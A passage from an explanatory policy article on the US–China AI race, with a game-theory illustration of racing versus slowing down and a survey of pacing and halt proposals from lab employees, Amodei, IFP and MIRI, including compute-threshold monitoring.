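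Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 20 points by leading, its rival loses 20, and each loses 100 in a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if both slow down, 25% if one races and 35% if both race. The table shows the expected result for the United States.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | 0 | −45 |
| United States races | −5 | −35 |

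Each country does best by doing what the other does. Each would slow down if it could be sure the other would, so a reliable way of checking might be enough to sustain an agreement. If the chances of a catastrophe were only 10% with one country racing and 15% with both, each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Both would still prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, but each would be tempted to cheat, so an agreement would need penalties as well as checks.

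Bessent and his critics disagree mostly about which of these cases is closer to the truth. Nobody can measure the chances, and people who already want to race have a reason to guess low.

### Proposals to slow down together

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which later passed 1,300 signatures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research done by AI. They did not ask for a slowdown now. The signatories say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text reprinted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

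OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Just under half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic, so they are not representative of the industry. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, complained that the letter was still "softpedaling" the danger.

IFP, an American policy institute, examined the letter's claims and found evidence that AI is doing a growing share of AI research, but much less evidence that this is speeding up overall progress. Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. IFP proposes that governments define in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous. A company that reached the limit would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. The plan's main attraction is that it would have little downside if the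 danger never appeared.

Amodei's essays have become more cautious about speed over the year. Semafor summarises his January essay as arguing that democracies must outpace autocracies but take care to avoid catastrophe. In June he called for mandatory tests in four areas, including biological weapons and loss of control, and for government power to block unsafe models. By September he wanted companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His plan has three steps:

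- Each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this whatever its rivals do.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing need not end the United States' lead. It would be hard to achieve both without China. By the calculation above, American companies can gain no more time than the length of their lead, which is now three to eight months. To gain a year or two and stay ahead, they would need either a much longer lead, perhaps through stricter chip controls, or a slowdown in China as well. The third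 step is therefore more important than its place at the end of the plan suggests.

Critics attacked the September plan from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks it would help Beijing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf's objection is a good reason to have governments set the pace, but it does not show that the current pace is safe.

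MIRI wants to halt frontier AI development rather than slow it. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a limit of, for example, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's 2024 model V3 took about three times the upper limit by the earlier estimate, so the ban would stop nearly all frontier training. People could keep using existing models.

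Inspectors would monitor chips as well as models. The draft bans groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, since these could make smaller training runs just as dangerous. These rules would be much harder to check than a ban on publishing weights, because a forbidden training run or experiment can stay secret. Scher and colleagues think the plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that advances in AI would weaken it. They also accept that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

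The general aim has public support. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

The American government has shown little interest in slowing down. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, ChinaTechNews reported. A week after the Washington summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Beijing may be more open to an agreement, at least on its own terms. Before the September talks, a commentary from China's state broadcaster proposed separating genuine security threats from technological competition, but demanded that Washington first prove its rules work on American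 companies. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to engage, since an uncontrolled AI could threaten its rule and would, in its view, most likely come from an American company.

### Which harms need China's participation?

Any slowdown or halt that lasts longer than the American lead requires China's participation. So does keeping dangerous biological abilities out of open-weight models for longer than the capability lag, because Chinese companies publish the best of those models. In both cases, parallel action by China could be enough without a treaty, if other countries could see it happening.

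China's cooperation is useful against the rest of biological misuse and against cyberattacks. Chinese safeguards would remove some of the easiest alternatives for attackers, and Chinese warnings would help defenders. But countries can screen DNA orders, prepare vaccines and repair software without either.

China's participation matters least for accidents at American companies, as long as competition with China doesn't become an excuse for careless testing. The same is true of another danger IFP describes, in which a company keeps its strongest models to itself and gains too much economic or political power. American law would have to deal with that danger even if China had no AI industry.
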